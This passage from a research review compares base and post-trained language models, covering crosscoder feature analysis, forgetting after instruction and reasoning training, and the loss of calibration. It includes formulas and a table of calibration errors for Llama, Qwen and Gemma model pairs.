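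Minder and colleagues then added features from the chat model to the base model's hidden states, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how closely the output probabilities matched the chat model's. Adding all the features removed 78 percent of the difference near the start of a response but 59 percent over whole responses. About 40 percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Post-training evidently puts a lot of information at these markers, much as a base model's hidden state at "A:" can reflect the question before it.

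The crosscoder can't show whether a chat-only feature is new or whether post-training made an existing feature activate on different text. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the approach to fine-tuning on narrow tasks. It also describes using the lengths of the two directions to separate shared features from those specific to one model.

### Similar internals can still produce new abilities

Even a very close match between two models wouldn't prove that post-training taught nothing. Training just 13 parameters substantially changed a model's mathematics score, and a similarity score averaged over many inputs could easily miss such a small change to the model. The choice of statements matters too. Du and colleagues included facts from the fine-tuning data, but the base model probably already knew them, since they were facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. A better test of new knowledge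 would trace facts that the base model couldn't state under any prompt.

The base model may also be an imperfect point of comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the pretraining data included part of the training set for GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Hewitt and colleagues noted that developers also increasingly add instructions and responses to pretraining data. If a model learns to answer questions during pretraining, comparing it with its post-trained version will understate how much training on instructions and responses can change a model.

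Most of these internal comparisons also use open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest model studied has 32 billion. They don't cover the long reinforcement learning runs behind current commercial models, which may change the network more than the post-training studied here.

### Knowledge that disappears after post-training

Post-training can also make a model worse at questions it used to answer. Research on continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another, often reports severe forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens in widely used models. It compares nearly 30 pairs, each consisting of a model before and after a stage of training, on about 100 sets of questions.

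They tracked individual questions, because an average can hide forgetting. If a model loses 10 percent of its right answers and gains as many new ones, its score stays the same. They also corrected for lucky guesses. With k options, and accuracies of a before training and b after it, guessing alone should make this share of answers change from right to wrong:

chance forgetting = [(1 − a) / (k − 1)] × (1 − b)

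For a four-option test with 70 percent accuracy both times, this is 3 percent.

The researchers called forgetting low if it affected less than 10 percent of questions, moderate from 10 to 20 percent, and high above 20 percent. Instruction tuning generally caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models tended to forget less after instruction tuning. Training base models on reasoning usually caused little forgetting overall, though losses were high for culture. It also brought large gains in mathematics and logic, and its gains were larger than those from instruction tuning.

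The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of answering each question correctly, and training changes nothing. By chance, 21 percent of its answers will change from right to wrong, and the correction will remove only 3 of those 21 points. This flaw exaggerates forgetting, so it doesn't undermine the finding that there was less forgetting than earlier research suggested.

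Some of the forgetting was also a failure to express answers. After mathematics training, one Qwen model often ignored the prompt and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. Some models trained on code put their answers inside programs. Harmon and colleagues say that a model that loses an answer has not necessarily lost the knowledge, and that many gains probably reflect better elicitation. The prompts also differed. Base models received worked examples to show the format, while instruction-tuned models received none but could reason before answering.

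### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

Post-training most clearly makes expression worse by reducing calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. In 2023, OpenAI measured this loss in GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU, using the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same problem in six newer pairs of models. They sorted answers into ten groups by probability and calculated

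calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average probability|

They tested each post-trained model with the base model's plain prompt and again in the chat format, to separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt. The errors in the table are in percentage points, and the post-trained models' accuracy was measured in the chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Error, base | Error, post-trained, plain prompt | Error, post-trained, chat format |
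|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but less well calibrated. It added an average of 13.1 points to the calibration error, and the chat format added another 2.7. The models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own rather than the user's. Some biases in the output were present before post-training, however. The small Qwen model that answered YES to every logic check already leaned toward YES in its base version.

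Pretraining should produce calibrated probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model that is 70 percent confident but right only 60 percent of the time could predict text better by lowering its confidence. Next-token training should therefore correct the mismatch if the model can easily detect it.

Rewarding right answers gives a model an incentive to put all its probability on one answer, even when it should still be unsure. Suppose one answer has a 60 percent chance of being right and another has 40 percent. A model that always gives the first earns the reward 60 percent of the time, while a model that chooses between them in proportion to those chances earns it only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

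Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration by sampling several answers and grouping those with the same meaning. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and instruction tuning with reinforcement learning disrupted this. Calibration also became unreliable when base models reasoned at length before answering, so a fair comparison must use the same response style.

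A poorly calibrated post-trained model can still have information about its uncertainty in its hidden states. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map from a post-trained model's final hidden states to those of its base model, without access to the correct answers. They then used the base model's output table to calculate probabilities. On trivia questions, the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 17.3 to 3.9 points, close to the 3.1 points they got by having the base model score the same answers.

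Most of it was probably in the output probabilities too. When Tan and colleagues used labelled answers to fit a single temperature, the calibration error fell to 2.3 points. A constant level of confidence can also give a low calibration error. But the Brier score rewards a model for being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and it was about as good with the fitted temperature as with the base model. So on these questions, post-training seems mainly to have distorted the scale of the probabilities. The linear map worked less well on some other sets of questions, leaving errors of 20 to 30 points.

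Newer reinforcement learning has not removed the problem. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training on checkable answers made models more overconfident in mathematics. Their calibration errors were already above 30 points before this training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that calibration suffers because developers generally don't measure it. Many benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

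Further training can repair some of the damage to calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning and fine-tuned it on seven tasks and on judging its own answers to them. Its average calibration error was then 3.4 points.
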